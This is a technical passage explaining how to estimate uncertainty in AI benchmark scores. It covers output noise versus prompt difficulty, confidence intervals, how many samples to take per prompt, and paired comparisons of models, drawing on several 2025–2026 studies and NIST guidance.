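The tester sees the success rates p̂_i and has to estimate B and W from them. Averaging p̂_i(1 − p̂_i) over the prompts looks like a natural estimate of W, but it comes out too small. With two samples of a prompt whose success probability is 0.5, the answers disagree half the time, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The other half of the time they agree, which gives zero. The average is 0.125, only half the true value of 0.25. In general it falls short by a factor of (K − 1)/K, so the unbiased estimator divides by that factor:

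Ŵ = (1/N) Σ [K/(K − 1)] p̂_i(1 − p̂_i)

For B, the tester starts with s², the variance of the p̂_i across prompts, with N − 1 in the denominator. This contains some output noise as well as real differences in difficulty, since its expected value is B + W/K. Subtracting the noise gives

B̂ = s² − Ŵ/K

On the invented benchmark with five samples per prompt, the uncorrected average would be about 0.08, and multiplying by 5/4 gives 0.10. The observed variance across prompts would be about 0.16, and subtracting 0.10/5 leaves 0.14. In real data, B̂ can be negative when the prompts differ very little, and testers then usually set it to zero.

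Neither estimator works with K = 1. Each p̂_i is then 0 or 1, so p̂_i(1 − p̂_i) is zero for every prompt, and the correction K/(K − 1) divides by zero. A single right answer could come from a prompt the checkpoint always solves or from a lucky attempt on a hard one. The population standard error at K = 1 requires only the total B + W, which can still be measured. As Zhou and colleagues point out, one pass is enough to calculate an error bar on the population target, but not an error bar on the fixed-set target or the limit on the gain.

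Zhang and colleagues use s² in place of B in their formula. Because s² already includes W/K, the formula counts some of the output noise twice. On the invented benchmark, it gives a population error of about 4.2 points instead of 4.0 with five samples, and 4.6 instead of 4.4 with two. This overestimate is cautious and shrinks as K grows, but s/√N is simpler and more accurate.

### Reading the probabilities directly

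On some tests, the output noise can be removed without repeated sampling. If a multiple-choice prompt makes the model give its answer as the first token, the softmax output includes the probability of the correct choice. Miller recommends using that probability as the prompt's score. W is then zero, and the standard error equals that from unlimited sampling. For evenly spread success probabilities, a single calculation per prompt cuts the variance by the full two-thirds.

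This method requires access to the token probabilities, and it works only if the first token determines the answer. For the question about Scotland's capital, the first token "Edinburgh" had a probability of only 66.5%, while the probability of a correct answer in any wording was about 89%. Models that reason before answering are much harder to score this way, because the probability of the final choice depends on the reasoning that precedes it. An exact score would require a sum over every possible chain of reasoning, and sampling is the practical way to estimate that sum.

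### Why a lower temperature is a poor substitute

Setting the temperature to 0 also brings W to zero, at least on a system with no rounding differences. Miller advises against doing it for that purpose, because the variance can move from W to B, and repeated sampling reduces only W.

His first example is a true-or-false test with one-token answers, where the success probabilities at temperature 1 are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, every probability above 0.5 becomes 1 and every probability below 0.5 becomes 0, so the model always succeeds on half the prompts and always fails on the rest. This raises B, the variance that remains no matter how many times each prompt is sampled, from 1/12 to 1/4.

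At temperature 1, the variance of a single answer was also 1/4, with 1/12 from the prompts and 1/6 from the outputs. Lowering the temperature therefore doesn't improve precision for the population target when a tester takes one sample per prompt, and it reduces precision considerably when the tester takes several.

In Miller's second example, the probabilities at temperature 1 are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, with an average of 2/3. Three quarters of them are above 0.5, so the success rate at temperature 0 is 3/4. (The paper misprints this as 1/4 at one point.) Lowering the temperature therefore raises the score by more than eight points with no change in the checkpoint, and B rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. The variance of a single answer falls slightly, from 2/9 to 3/16, but this doesn't help if the score at temperature 0 is not the quantity we want to estimate.

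These examples are deliberately simple, and temperature has a more complicated effect on long answers. The argument does not apply to a tester who wants to study the model at temperature 0, for instance because a product will run it that way. Wang adds that lowering the temperature or fixing the random seed is brittle, since it removes the noise only for exactly the same model. The next checkpoint in a training run can give different answers for reasons unrelated to improvement. Lowering the temperature also generally changes the expected score, while fixing the seed does not.

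### From a standard error to an interval

If the whole test were repeated many times and a 95% confidence interval computed each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. This method relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve. For the invented benchmark, with five samples per prompt and a score of 60%, the interval is about 52% to 68% for the population target and 57% to 63% for the fixed-set target.

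The *bootstrap* replaces the normal curve with simulation. For the population target, the computer draws N prompts at random from the benchmark, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps each prompt's K results together, because resampling the 500 outcomes one by one would repeat the pooling error. It then averages all the drawn results. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval.

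Zhou and colleagues mostly used a two-level version, which also redraws the K results within each chosen prompt. Like the formula by Zhang's team, this counts some output noise twice. In their simulations with 99 problems, this made the intervals at most 4.8% wider, which roughly offset the ordinary bootstrap's slightly narrow intervals. The two-level intervals contained the population average 94.9% to 95.6% of the time and the ordinary ones 93.5% to 94.8%, so either method is good enough for most purposes.

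For the fixed-set target, a bootstrap that holds the prompts constant and redraws only their results gives an interval that is too narrow. It uses the uncorrected p̂_i(1 − p̂_i), which multiplies the interval's width by √((K − 1)/K), making it about 11% too narrow at five samples and 29% at two. In the same simulations, this interval contained the true value 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 91% to 95% for a normal interval based on Ŵ.

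### When prompts come in families

All of these population intervals assume that the prompts are independent. Many benchmarks break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage or building many variants from one template. Miller corrects for this with the *clustered* standard error, which adds up how far the scores in each group deviate together from the average. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error for Anthropic models was about three times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger.

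Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how the number of templates used to generate school maths problems affects the precision of a score. A small maths model tried each problem 16 times. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between draws. With ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points. The ordinary interval stayed about as wide, so the share of nominal 95% intervals that contained the true average fell from 99% to 51%. Trying each problem 16 times did not prevent this, because more tries on the same variants provide no information about other templates.

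Resampling whole templates instead of single problems helps if there are enough templates. In Qiu's tests, intervals computed this way contained the true average 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with ten. On SWE-bench Verified, with 40 tasks from two code repositories, they contained it 53% of the time. With one repository they never did, because a single group cannot be used to estimate how much groups differ.

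Qiu instead estimates the correlation within groups from earlier results, then multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. The formula is the same as for repeated samples, with variants of a template in place of answers to a prompt. On the maths problems the correlation was 0.74, so with ten variants per template the interval should be √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or about 2.8, times as wide. This brought coverage back to between 93% and 98%, but it requires earlier results from similar problems, which the makers of a new benchmark may not have.

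### Small benchmarks

Normal intervals become unreliable when there are few prompts or when the score is close to 0 or 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, illustrate this with benchmarks such as a 20-question test of tool use. If a model gets all 20 questions right, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width, even though 20 successes don't prove that the model never fails. If it gets 19 right, the interval extends past 100%. The table shows the intervals that three methods give for these two results.

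| Correct answers | Normal interval | Wilson interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 85.4% to 104.6% | 76.4% to 99.1% | 76.2% to 98.8% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

The *Wilson interval* contains every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, where the standard error is calculated from that true rate rather than the observed score. For example, with 20 questions, a true rate of 85% has a standard error of 8 points. A perfect score is 15 points away, which is less than 1.96 standard errors, so the interval for a perfect score includes 85%. The Bayesian interval here starts from a *prior* that treats every rate between 0 and 100% as equally plausible. After S successes in N tries, the updated beliefs, or *posterior*, follow a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + N − S, and the interval is the middle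 95% of that distribution.

To test the methods, the team drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 sets of results for each, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and they did so less often with fewer questions. The bootstrap also failed on small tests. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, every resample is also all correct, so the interval again has no width. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to the intended coverage at every size.

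Bowyer and colleagues call the failure of the normal interval "fairly catastrophic". That description fits a benchmark of ten questions, but coverage of 92.5% instead of 95% is a modest shortfall, and the pooling error at 100 prompts is far worse. Still, the Wilson interval takes one line of code and works just as well on large benchmarks, so there is little reason not to use it for a single pass.

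The simple Wilson and Beta formulas assume independent outcomes, so they don't apply to repeated samples. The pooled interval that Zhou and colleagues found to be wrong in both directions was a Wilson interval. For questions in groups, Bowyer and colleagues propose a model in which each group's success probability is drawn from a Beta distribution whose mean is the overall accuracy θ. Another parameter, estimated partly from the data, controls how much the groups differ. They designed the model for passages with several questions, but it also fits K answers to one prompt if each prompt counts as a group.

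In their simulations, the Bayesian method was the only one that gave correct coverage for grouped questions at every test size. Clustered standard errors gave too little coverage on small tests. The Bayesian method had an advantage because the simulated data came from the model it assumes. When the team drew the true accuracies from distributions that did not match the prior, its coverage was generally still no worse than that of normal intervals.

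### Bayesian intervals for repeated samples

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, apply the uniform prior to each question separately. If a model solves question i in c_i of K tries, the estimate of its success probability is

m_i = (c_i + 1)/(K + 2)

The overall estimate is the average of the m_i, and its variance is Σ m_i(1 − m_i) / [N²(K + 3)]. These formulas are exact for any number of questions and tries, and they extend to graders that award partial credit. The interval is for the average score on the test's own questions, so it does not include uncertainty from how those questions were chosen.

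With a uniform prior, this method always ranks models in the same order as their average scores, because the estimate is a rescaled average. The rescaling can cause trouble when the number itself matters, because the prior has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every question. On the invented benchmark with five samples per prompt, that adds 200 imaginary results to 500 real ones, so an average score of 60% becomes an estimate of 57.1%. The 95% interval then runs from about 54.3% to 59.9%, which just excludes the true value.

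The pull is strong because 60 of the 100 prompts have success probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which are very unlikely under a uniform prior. It weakens with more samples, and at 80 tries per prompt the estimate is 59.8%. Hariri and colleagues also allow priors based on earlier results, such as those from a previous version of the model, and show how to convert their standard deviation into one for the plain average. The plain average with its converted error is safer for reporting a score when there are only a few samples per prompt.

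Another solution is to learn the prior from the benchmark itself. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) models the success probabilities across tasks as a mixture of one to four Beta distributions and chooses the mixture that best explains the observed counts. If most tasks are very easy or very hard for the model, the fitted distribution will have most of its weight near 0 and 1, so it will not pull the estimates for those tasks towards 50%.

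Their intervals include the uncertainty from having a limited number of tasks. On a 30-problem maths test with five tries per problem, the intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. These intervals were for measures of success over 60 tries, not the plain average. All of them contained a reference value based on 80 tries per problem, but this is a weak test of the method. The reference came from the same 30 problems, so an interval wide enough to allow for new problems should easily contain it.

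*Hierarchical* models extend the idea to more levels. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, groups repeats within items, items within subdomains and subdomains within domains, and estimates all the levels together. Each estimate moves partway towards its group's average, and moves further when it is based on less data, which statisticians call *partial pooling*. For example, a model that solved a hacking task in both of two attempts would get an estimated success rate below 100%, and lower still if it had failed most similar tasks.

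The institute designed the method for expensive agent tests, where a single task can cost hundreds of dollars and an evaluation may have fewer than 20 data points. The method is also useful for safety thresholds. If a developer has promised to act once a model scores above 25% on a test of dangerous capabilities, scores of 24.9% and 25.1% warrant almost the same concern. The posterior gives the probability that the true rate is above 25%, which is a better basis for deciding whether to act than the score alone.

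This approach adds work for the tester, who has to specify the levels and the priors, run a simulation to approximate the posterior, and check that the simulation has converged. Luettgau and colleagues themselves rate the difficulty of this quality control as high. With so few data points, the priors can also have a large effect on the result, so it makes sense to repeat the analysis with different ones.

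### Mixed models

Keller and colleagues recommend a related tool, the *generalized linear mixed model*, which is common in other sciences but rare in AI testing. In its simplest form, it assigns an ability a to each AI model and a difficulty d_i to each question, and sets

log(p_i/(1 − p_i)) = a − d_i

The analysis treats the difficulties as "random effects", meaning draws from a distribution, usually a normal one. The tester can then use the fitted distribution to calculate how a model would do on new questions of the same kind.

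The team tried this with 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). In NIST's published GPQA-Diamond results, all the methods gave similar accuracy estimates, but their intervals differed. For the population target, the interval based on benchmark size alone was valid but the widest. Averaging several trials per question narrowed it, as the formula (B + W/K)/N predicts, and the mixed model narrowed it further. For the fixed-set target, the interval based on benchmark size alone was much too wide, because it counted differences between questions as error.

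The mixed model gains precision by making more assumptions. The simple version above assumes that each question is equally hard for every AI model, after allowing for ability, and that question difficulties follow a bell curve. If a benchmark mixes very easy questions with nearly impossible ones, a single bell curve fits badly and the interval may be too narrow. NIST limits its claim to "well specified" statistical models and notes that the method offers some ways to check the assumptions. Simple averages over prompts need fewer assumptions, so they remain a sensible default, with the mixed model as a second analysis.

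The fitted model also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. On BIG-Bench Hard, a group of AI models averaged roughly 83% both on "Penguins in a Table", a set of word problems about small tables, and on "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent on each table question than on each logic question, but their performance varied more across the table questions. More of the variance on the logic questions therefore came from the outputs, so repeated samples would improve the population estimate more for those questions.

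## How much repetition gains on real benchmarks, and how many samples to take

The gain from repeated sampling depends on the ratio of W to B, which testers have to measure for each model and benchmark. In results from 2025 and 2026, the reduction in the variance of the population estimate from taking many samples per prompt ranged from almost nothing to a factor of four. A fourfold reduction in variance halves the standard error.

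### Fifty samples per prompt

Zhang and colleagues took 50 samples per prompt, at temperature 0.7, from four open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The benchmarks were MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GSM8K (school maths problems), IFEval (following precise instructions) and MuSR (reasoning about short stories). The table shows standard errors for the population target, in percentage points. The first figure in each cell is for one sample per prompt, calculated from the model's average score, and the second is the team's figure for 50 samples.

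| Benchmark | Prompts | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12,187 | 0.45 → 0.39 | 0.44 → 0.40 | 0.45 → 0.36 | 0.44 → 0.29 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.97 → 0.68 | 0.58 → 0.45 | 0.82 → 0.65 | 0.99 → 0.73 |
| IFEval | 541 | 1.95 → 1.51 | 1.71 → 1.42 | 1.95 → 1.64 | 2.15 → 1.65 |
| MuSR | 756 | 1.65 → 1.00 | 1.80 → 1.40 | 1.82 → 0.98 | 1.82 → 0.91 |

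For the larger Llama model on MMLU-Pro, nearly 600,000 extra answers lowered the standard error by only 0.04 points. On MuSR, taking 50 samples halved Ministral's standard error. Halving it without repeated sampling would take four times as many prompts.

The team also ran each model with greedy decoding. The greedy score was higher than the sampled average for all four models on IFEval and MMLU-Pro, and lower for all four on MuSR. The largest gap was on MuSR, where the smaller Llama model scored 24.8% with greedy decoding and averaged 29.0% when sampled. On IFEval the same model scored 74.5% with greedy decoding and averaged 71.1% when sampled. The paper's text reports this 3.4-point gap for GSM8K, but its table shows a gap of only half a point there. With 50 samples per prompt, the IFEval average on those 541 prompts is accurate to within about 0.2 points, so the gap comes from a difference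 in success rate between the two decoding rules and not from luck in the samples.

The paper also reports the gap between the best and worst single passes, and some of these gaps are suspiciously large. If samples are independent, the best and worst of 50 passes should be about 4.5 standard deviations apart, where the standard deviation is √(W/N). For Qwen on GSM8K, the expected gap is 2.2 points and the observed gap was 2.3. For the smaller Llama model, the observed gap was 18.6 points on GSM8K, where about 3 is expected, and 10.0 points on MMLU-Pro, where about 1 is expected. Ordinary sampling noise would almost never produce the two Llama gaps. A faulty pass is a more likely cause, so they are poor evidence of how much a single run's score usually varies by chance.

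### Sixteen models on 99 programming problems

Zhou and colleagues measured the limit on the gain directly. In March 2026 they collected the 100 most recent free problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, and gave them to 16 models from five providers. Each model tried each problem five times with a detailed prompt and five times with a minimal one, at temperature 0.3 where the provider allowed it. LeetCode's judge ran each program against hidden tests. The team dropped one problem because five responses to it were missing, which left 15,840 graded programs.

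They also left two models out of their summary figures because those models had run under different settings. For the other 14, the limit on variance reduction, 1 + W/B, ranged from 1.05 for Qwen-Turbo to 1.71 for Gemini 3 Flash, with a median of 1.34. Unlimited repetition would therefore narrow the median model's confidence interval by 14%, and no model's by more than 23%. The limits are low because, on average, a model got the same result on every run for about 80% of the problems.

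Running each problem five times narrows the median model's interval by about 11%, which is most of what repetition can achieve. The tester could get the same precision by adding about 25 problems and running each problem once. That takes 25 more generations per model, compared with 396 for four extra runs of all 99 problems.

The resulting intervals were too wide to support most of the leaderboard's rankings. When the team compared neighbouring models by resampling the same problems for both, 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs, including all of the top three, were statistically indistinguishable at the 95% level. GPT-4.1 beat the smaller GPT-4.1 mini in only 57% of the resamples. For every model but one, the 95% interval for its rank covered two to four places. The limit of 1.34 applies to a single model's score, not to the difference between two models on the same prompts, where Wang found that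 output noise usually dominates.

The estimate of the limit seems fairly solid for this benchmark. Switching from the detailed prompt to the minimal one changed a model's limit by 0.05 in the median case and by 0.16 at most. Across random subsets of 50 problems, the median limit mostly stayed between 1.25 and 1.44. Repetition probably looks slightly more useful than it is, because variation in the judge's timing adds some grader noise to W. About 7% of the runs failed by exceeding the time limit, and the same program may pass on one submission and fail on the next.

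### Teaching tasks and computer use

A higher temperature doesn't always make repetition much more useful. In *L2-Bench*, Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,000 language-teaching tasks, such as planning a lesson or giving feedback to a learner. They ran each task three times with the providers' default settings, which included a temperature of 1.0 for several models. Another language model graded the answers against weighted criteria. Differences between tasks accounted for 85% to 92% of the variance in a model's overall score.

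Like the formula from Zhang's team, theirs counts run-to-run noise twice, by adding it to a variance that already contains it. With this corrected, the limit is about 1.3 to 1.6, close to the range for the programming problems, and the three runs would have narrowed the intervals by roughly 8% to 14%. The team concluded that three runs were enough, which is reasonable for the population target. With 1,000 tasks, the standard errors were already between 0.3 and 0.7 points.

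Repetition gained even less in a test of a recent agent. In *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its low reasoning setting, five times on each of 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates a desktop computer using screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. The model got full credit on 42 tasks in all five runs, on two tasks in four runs, and on the other six in none.

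These counts give a W of 0.008 and a B of about 0.106, so the limit is about 1.08, and unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by less than 4%. The average score, including partial credit, was 90.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points between runs. Four runs scored 91.6%, and the fifth scored 87.6% because both occasional failures happened in that run.

The 1.8 points measure the spread between runs on these 50 tasks, not the uncertainty about other tasks. If the 50 tasks had been drawn at random, the standard error of the full-credit rate would be about 4.6 points, even with five runs of each task. The team instead selected them to resemble the full set of 295, so its estimate for that set is probably more accurate than a random draw would give.

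Five tries instead of one raised GPT-6 Astra's full-credit rate only from 87.2% to 88.0%, but agents in general are less consistent. The weaker open-weight models that Bjarnason's team tested on software repairs gained up to 24.9 points from extra tries.

### What raises or lowers the gain

The gain from repetition depends mostly on the share of prompts with success probabilities near 50%. A prompt contributes 0.25 to W at a success probability of 50%, 0.09 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%. Prompts near 50% also keep B low, because their success probabilities are close together. Ministral averaged 50.8% on MuSR, and most of its success probabilities must have been well away from 0 and 1 to give such a large gain. Guessing may be part of the reason, since MuSR is multiple-choice and a model that guesses between two options has a 50% chance on every question, however hard.

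Temperature also affects the gain, because lowering it usually shrinks W. Zhou and colleagues warn that their limits apply only to a temperature of 0.3, below the 0.6 to 1.0 common in tests that count success in any of several tries. Comparing their results with those of Zhang's team at 0.7 can't isolate the effect of temperature, because the models and tasks also differed. The language-teaching test had a modest limit even at a temperature of about 1, possibly because its score combines many criteria. Such a score usually varies less between runs than a single pass or fail, because small gains and losses partly cancel out.

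Longer outputs give samples more chances to diverge. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is one reason success probabilities were closer to 0 and 1 on GSM8K, where the reasoning is short, than on the other three benchmarks. But GSM8K was also the easiest of the four, so length may not be the cause. Different outputs can also earn the same score. On one OSWorld task, cleaning up film titles in a spreadsheet, GPT-6 Astra got full credit in all five runs but took between two and seven batches of actions. In the longest run it entered a separate formula for successive rows, and in the shortest it filled the whole column at once.

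The timing of an agent's environment can also affect how much its results vary between runs. When Aggarwal and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a much faster connection to the desktop, it sometimes received a screenshot before the program had finished opening a window. The number of tasks with mixed results rose from two to five, and the limit rose from about 1.08 to 1.2. With so few tasks, these increases may be due to chance.

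A model close to a perfect score has little variance to reduce. The larger Llama model averaged 95.3% on GSM8K, and 50 samples cut its variance by a factor of 1.7, but this lowered the standard error by only 0.13 points. But the score alone doesn't determine the ratio of W to B, because a model may fail the same prompts every time or different prompts each time.

### The best number of samples for a given budget

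More samples per prompt leave less money for new prompts. Suppose a new prompt with a checked answer costs c_p and each generation costs c_g. A benchmark with N prompts and K samples of each then costs

C = N(c_p + K c_g)

A tester with a budget of C can afford C/(c_p + K c_g) prompts. Putting this number in place of N in the population variance, (B + W/K)/N, gives

(B + W/K)(c_p + K c_g)/C = (B c_p + W c_g + K B c_g + W c_p/K)/C

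The first two terms in the last bracket do not depend on K. The third grows with K, because repeats use up money that could have bought prompts. The fourth shrinks, because repeats average away output noise. The sum is smallest where its derivative with respect to K is zero:

B c_g − W c_p/K² = 0

K* = √(W c_p / (B c_g))

In the invented benchmark of 100 prompts, W is 0.10 and B is 0.14. If each prompt uses as much of the budget as 35 generations, K* is √(0.10 × 35/0.14) = √25 = 5. The table shows what a budget of 4,000 generations would allow.

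| Samples per prompt (K) | Affordable prompts (N) | Population standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | 4.65 |
| 2 | 108 | 4.19 |
| 3 | 105 | 4.06 |
| 5 | 100 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 89 | 4.11 |
| 20 | 73 | 4.46 |

Taking anywhere from three to ten samples comes within 3% of the best result, so a rough estimate of the costs is enough to choose a number. A single sample is the most wasteful choice in the table.

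If prompts are free, the formula gives K* = 0, so the best choice is the minimum of one sample per prompt. A new prompt helps average out both the luck of which prompts were chosen and the randomness in the model's answers, while another sample of an old prompt helps average out only the randomness in the answers. Prompts are effectively free when a published benchmark has more of them than the tester has the budget to run. In that case it makes sense to run as many different prompts as possible, chosen at random, before repeating any.

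On the programming problems, W/B was about 0.28. Zhou and colleagues calculate that repetition becomes worthwhile once a problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a generation, the point where K* passes 1. But K must be a whole number, and going from K samples to K + 1 is worthwhile only when c_p/c_g is greater than K(K + 1)B/W. The second sample is therefore worth taking only when a problem costs more than about seven times as much as a generation. Five samples are the best choice when that ratio is about 88.

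Writing a new problem, checking its solution and building its tests could easily cost far more than that. If a problem cost $50 and a generation one cent, K* would be 37, but five samples would give an interval only 2% wider than 37 would. A tester can therefore lose little by stopping early, even when K* is large.

Agents change the balance because each attempt is expensive. GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.71 per OSWorld task at its extra-high reasoning setting. If a new task cost $71 to write and test, it would cost 100 times as much as an attempt, and K* would be between 2 and 3, using the W and B from the five runs at the low setting. This is only a rough guide, and Zhou and colleagues call their formula illustrative because real costs vary between problems and models.

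The formula is no help with the fixed-set target, because the prompts are already chosen and only output noise matters. To reach a standard error of SE on that target, a tester needs

K = W/(N × SE²)

For the invented benchmark and a standard error of one point, this is 0.10/(100 × 0.01²), or 10 samples per prompt.

### A pilot of two or three runs

To use either formula, the tester needs an estimate of W, which requires at least two runs. For a prompt with success probability p, exactly one of two answers is correct with probability 2p(1 − p), so W is about half the share of prompts that the model gets right in one run and wrong in the other. Subtracting W from μ(1 − μ), where μ is the average score, gives B.

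On the invented benchmark, two runs would disagree on about 20 of the 100 prompts. That gives a W of 0.10, a B of 0.24 − 0.10 = 0.14 and a limit of 1.71. By chance, the count could easily be 17 or 23, which would put the limit at 1.5 or 1.9. The estimate is still accurate enough to show that unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by about a quarter at most.

Zhou and colleagues checked this idea by estimating the limit from two or three runs on half of their problems and comparing it with the other half. The average error was between 0.18 and 0.27. Using all five runs reduced it only to 0.16, because most of the error came from how the problems were split. They recommend doing a pilot of two or three runs, then using the rest of the budget on new problems unless the limit turns out to be high.

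Repeated answers have other uses as well. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used theirs to find mislabelled questions.

### What official guidance recommends

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited public comments on a draft guide, AI 800-2, from January to March 2026. The draft lists the number of trials per test item among the settings an evaluator should choose. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft treats this number mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, and they use five runs per task in their own agent tests.

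The Princeton University group argues that two agents with the same accuracy can differ in consistency. One may always fail on the same tasks, while the other fails on different tasks each time. A company can keep the first agent away from the tasks it fails, but it can't predict when the second will fail. The group tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and found that reliability improved only slightly between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy rose steadily.

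NIST's framing is right when the goal is a precise estimate. Requiring five runs would have barely improved GPT-6 Astra's population estimate on OSWorld, and the money would have been better spent on more tasks. But a tester has to repeat tasks to learn whether an agent is consistent, so the researchers have a good case when a company plans to let an agent work unsupervised. A compromise would be to require two or three runs of every agent, and more for agents whose results vary.

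The NAAIMES guidance, published in July 2026, also recommends several trials per item. It sets no minimum, but recommends that evaluators weigh the number against their budget and record their choice. It suggests a small pilot run first, mainly to catch mistakes and limit costs. If the pilot ran each item twice, it could also be used to estimate W.

The guidance also advises evaluators who adjust their prompts or settings to use separate items for the final score, and suggests reserving 20% to 30% of the items for this. This is sound advice, because a score on items used for tuning would be too high. But testing on so few items could lose more precision than repeated trials gain. If only 25 of the invented benchmark's 100 prompts were left for the final test, the population standard error with five samples per prompt would be 8 points instead of 4, and even unlimited samples would only reduce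 it to 7.5. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of items matters more. On a small benchmark, evaluators would do better to tune on a handful of prompts and keep the rest for the final score.

AI companies have been slow to adopt repeated runs, at least when testing agents. Bjarnason's team described one run per task as standard in model releases, and cost is an obvious reason. Aggarwal and colleagues put the cost of testing GPT-5.4 on CUA-World-Long, a benchmark of long computer tasks, at about $4,000, so two more runs for a pilot would add about $8,000.

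## Comparing two models on the same prompts

When two models answer the same prompts, a tester can subtract one model's result from the other's on each prompt and average the differences. This *paired comparison* gives the same gap as subtracting the two overall scores, but usually with a smaller standard error. A prompt that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels. Most of the remaining variation is often randomness in the outputs, and averaging repeated samples of each prompt can reduce its effect.

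### The variance of a difference

Call the models old and new, with success probabilities p_old and p_new on each prompt. If each model had its own set of N prompts, the variances of their scores would simply add up. On shared prompts, the between-prompt part shrinks to

B_diff = B_old + B_new − 2 Cov(p_old, p_new)

The covariance, Cov, is positive when the two models tend to succeed on the same prompts. B_diff is also the variance of p_new − p_old across prompts, so it is zero if the new model is better by the same amount on every prompt. With K samples per prompt from each model,

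variance of the difference = (B_diff + (W_old + W_new)/K)/N

Each model draws its answers independently, so pairing does not cancel the output noise. For the fixed-set target, B_diff drops out, as B did for a single score.

Miller calls the gain from pairing "free", since it takes no extra answers, and works through a case in which both models' success probabilities lie evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. The separate variances of 1/12 add up to 1/6. The covariance is 1/24, so pairing subtracts 1/12 and halves the between-prompt part. (Miller's paper gives the remainder as 1/9 instead of 1/12, a slip that also makes its later sample sizes too large.)

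### A second model on the 100 prompts

Suppose the old model is the checkpoint from the invented benchmark, and the new one differs only on the middle 40 prompts, where its success probability is 0.6 instead of 0.5. Its true average is 64%, four points higher. The variances are

B_diff = 0.4 × 0.1² − 0.04² = 0.0024

W_old + W_new = 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.196

The table shows the standard error of the four-point difference for the population target, in percentage points.

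| Samples per prompt (K) | Pairing ignored | Paired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 6.1 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 5.3 | 1.1 |
| No limit | 5.2 | 0.5 |

With one sample per prompt, the standard error is larger than the difference. The old model would score higher in about 15% of such comparisons and tie in another 6%. With 20 samples per prompt, the difference is 3.6 standard errors, so a tester is unlikely to miss it. Unlimited repetition would cut the variance of the paired difference by a factor of 83, but it would cut the variance of the old model's score alone by a factor of only 1.71. A tester who repeated every prompt but ignored the pairing would lose almost all of that gain.

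After one pass by each model, all the evidence about the difference comes from the prompts on which they disagree. Here the new model would typically win 12 prompts and lose 8. The *sign test* calculates how often a fair coin would give such an uneven split, using

z = (wins − losses)/√(wins + losses) = 4/√20 = 0.9

A difference between two models is usually called significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Wang shows that the sign test, the bootstrap over prompts and the paired standard error give nearly the same answer, so the choice between them rarely matters. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared four tests on seven pairs of models with close scores, and the tests agreed on six. On the seventh, one test gave a p-value of 0.049 and another 0.054.

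A small benchmark may produce too few disagreements for any test to reach significance. An exact sign test needs at least six, all in the same direction, to reach the 5% level. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compares harnesses (the scaffolds around an agent) on 45 hard tasks. Even if every disagreement favoured the same harness, the comparison would have only a 62% chance of a significant result. With 447 tasks, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a 5.2-point difference.

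### Planning a comparison

The *power* of a test is the chance that it detects a real difference of a given size. For 80% power at the 5% level and a true difference of δ, Miller's formula for the number of prompts is

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (B_diff + (W_old + W_new)/K)/δ²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For the two invented models and one sample per prompt, this gives

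7.85 × 0.1984/0.04² ≈ 970 prompts

With only the original 100 prompts, solving the same formula for K gives about 11 samples per prompt. This plan takes 2,200 answers from the two models together, compared with about 1,950 for the first plan. Another answer to an old prompt is therefore almost as useful as an answer to a new one, and it is usually much easier to get.

A single pass on the 100 prompts has only about 15% power. It would also exaggerate any difference it detected, because the observed gap must be at least 8.7 points, more than twice the true gap, to be significant.

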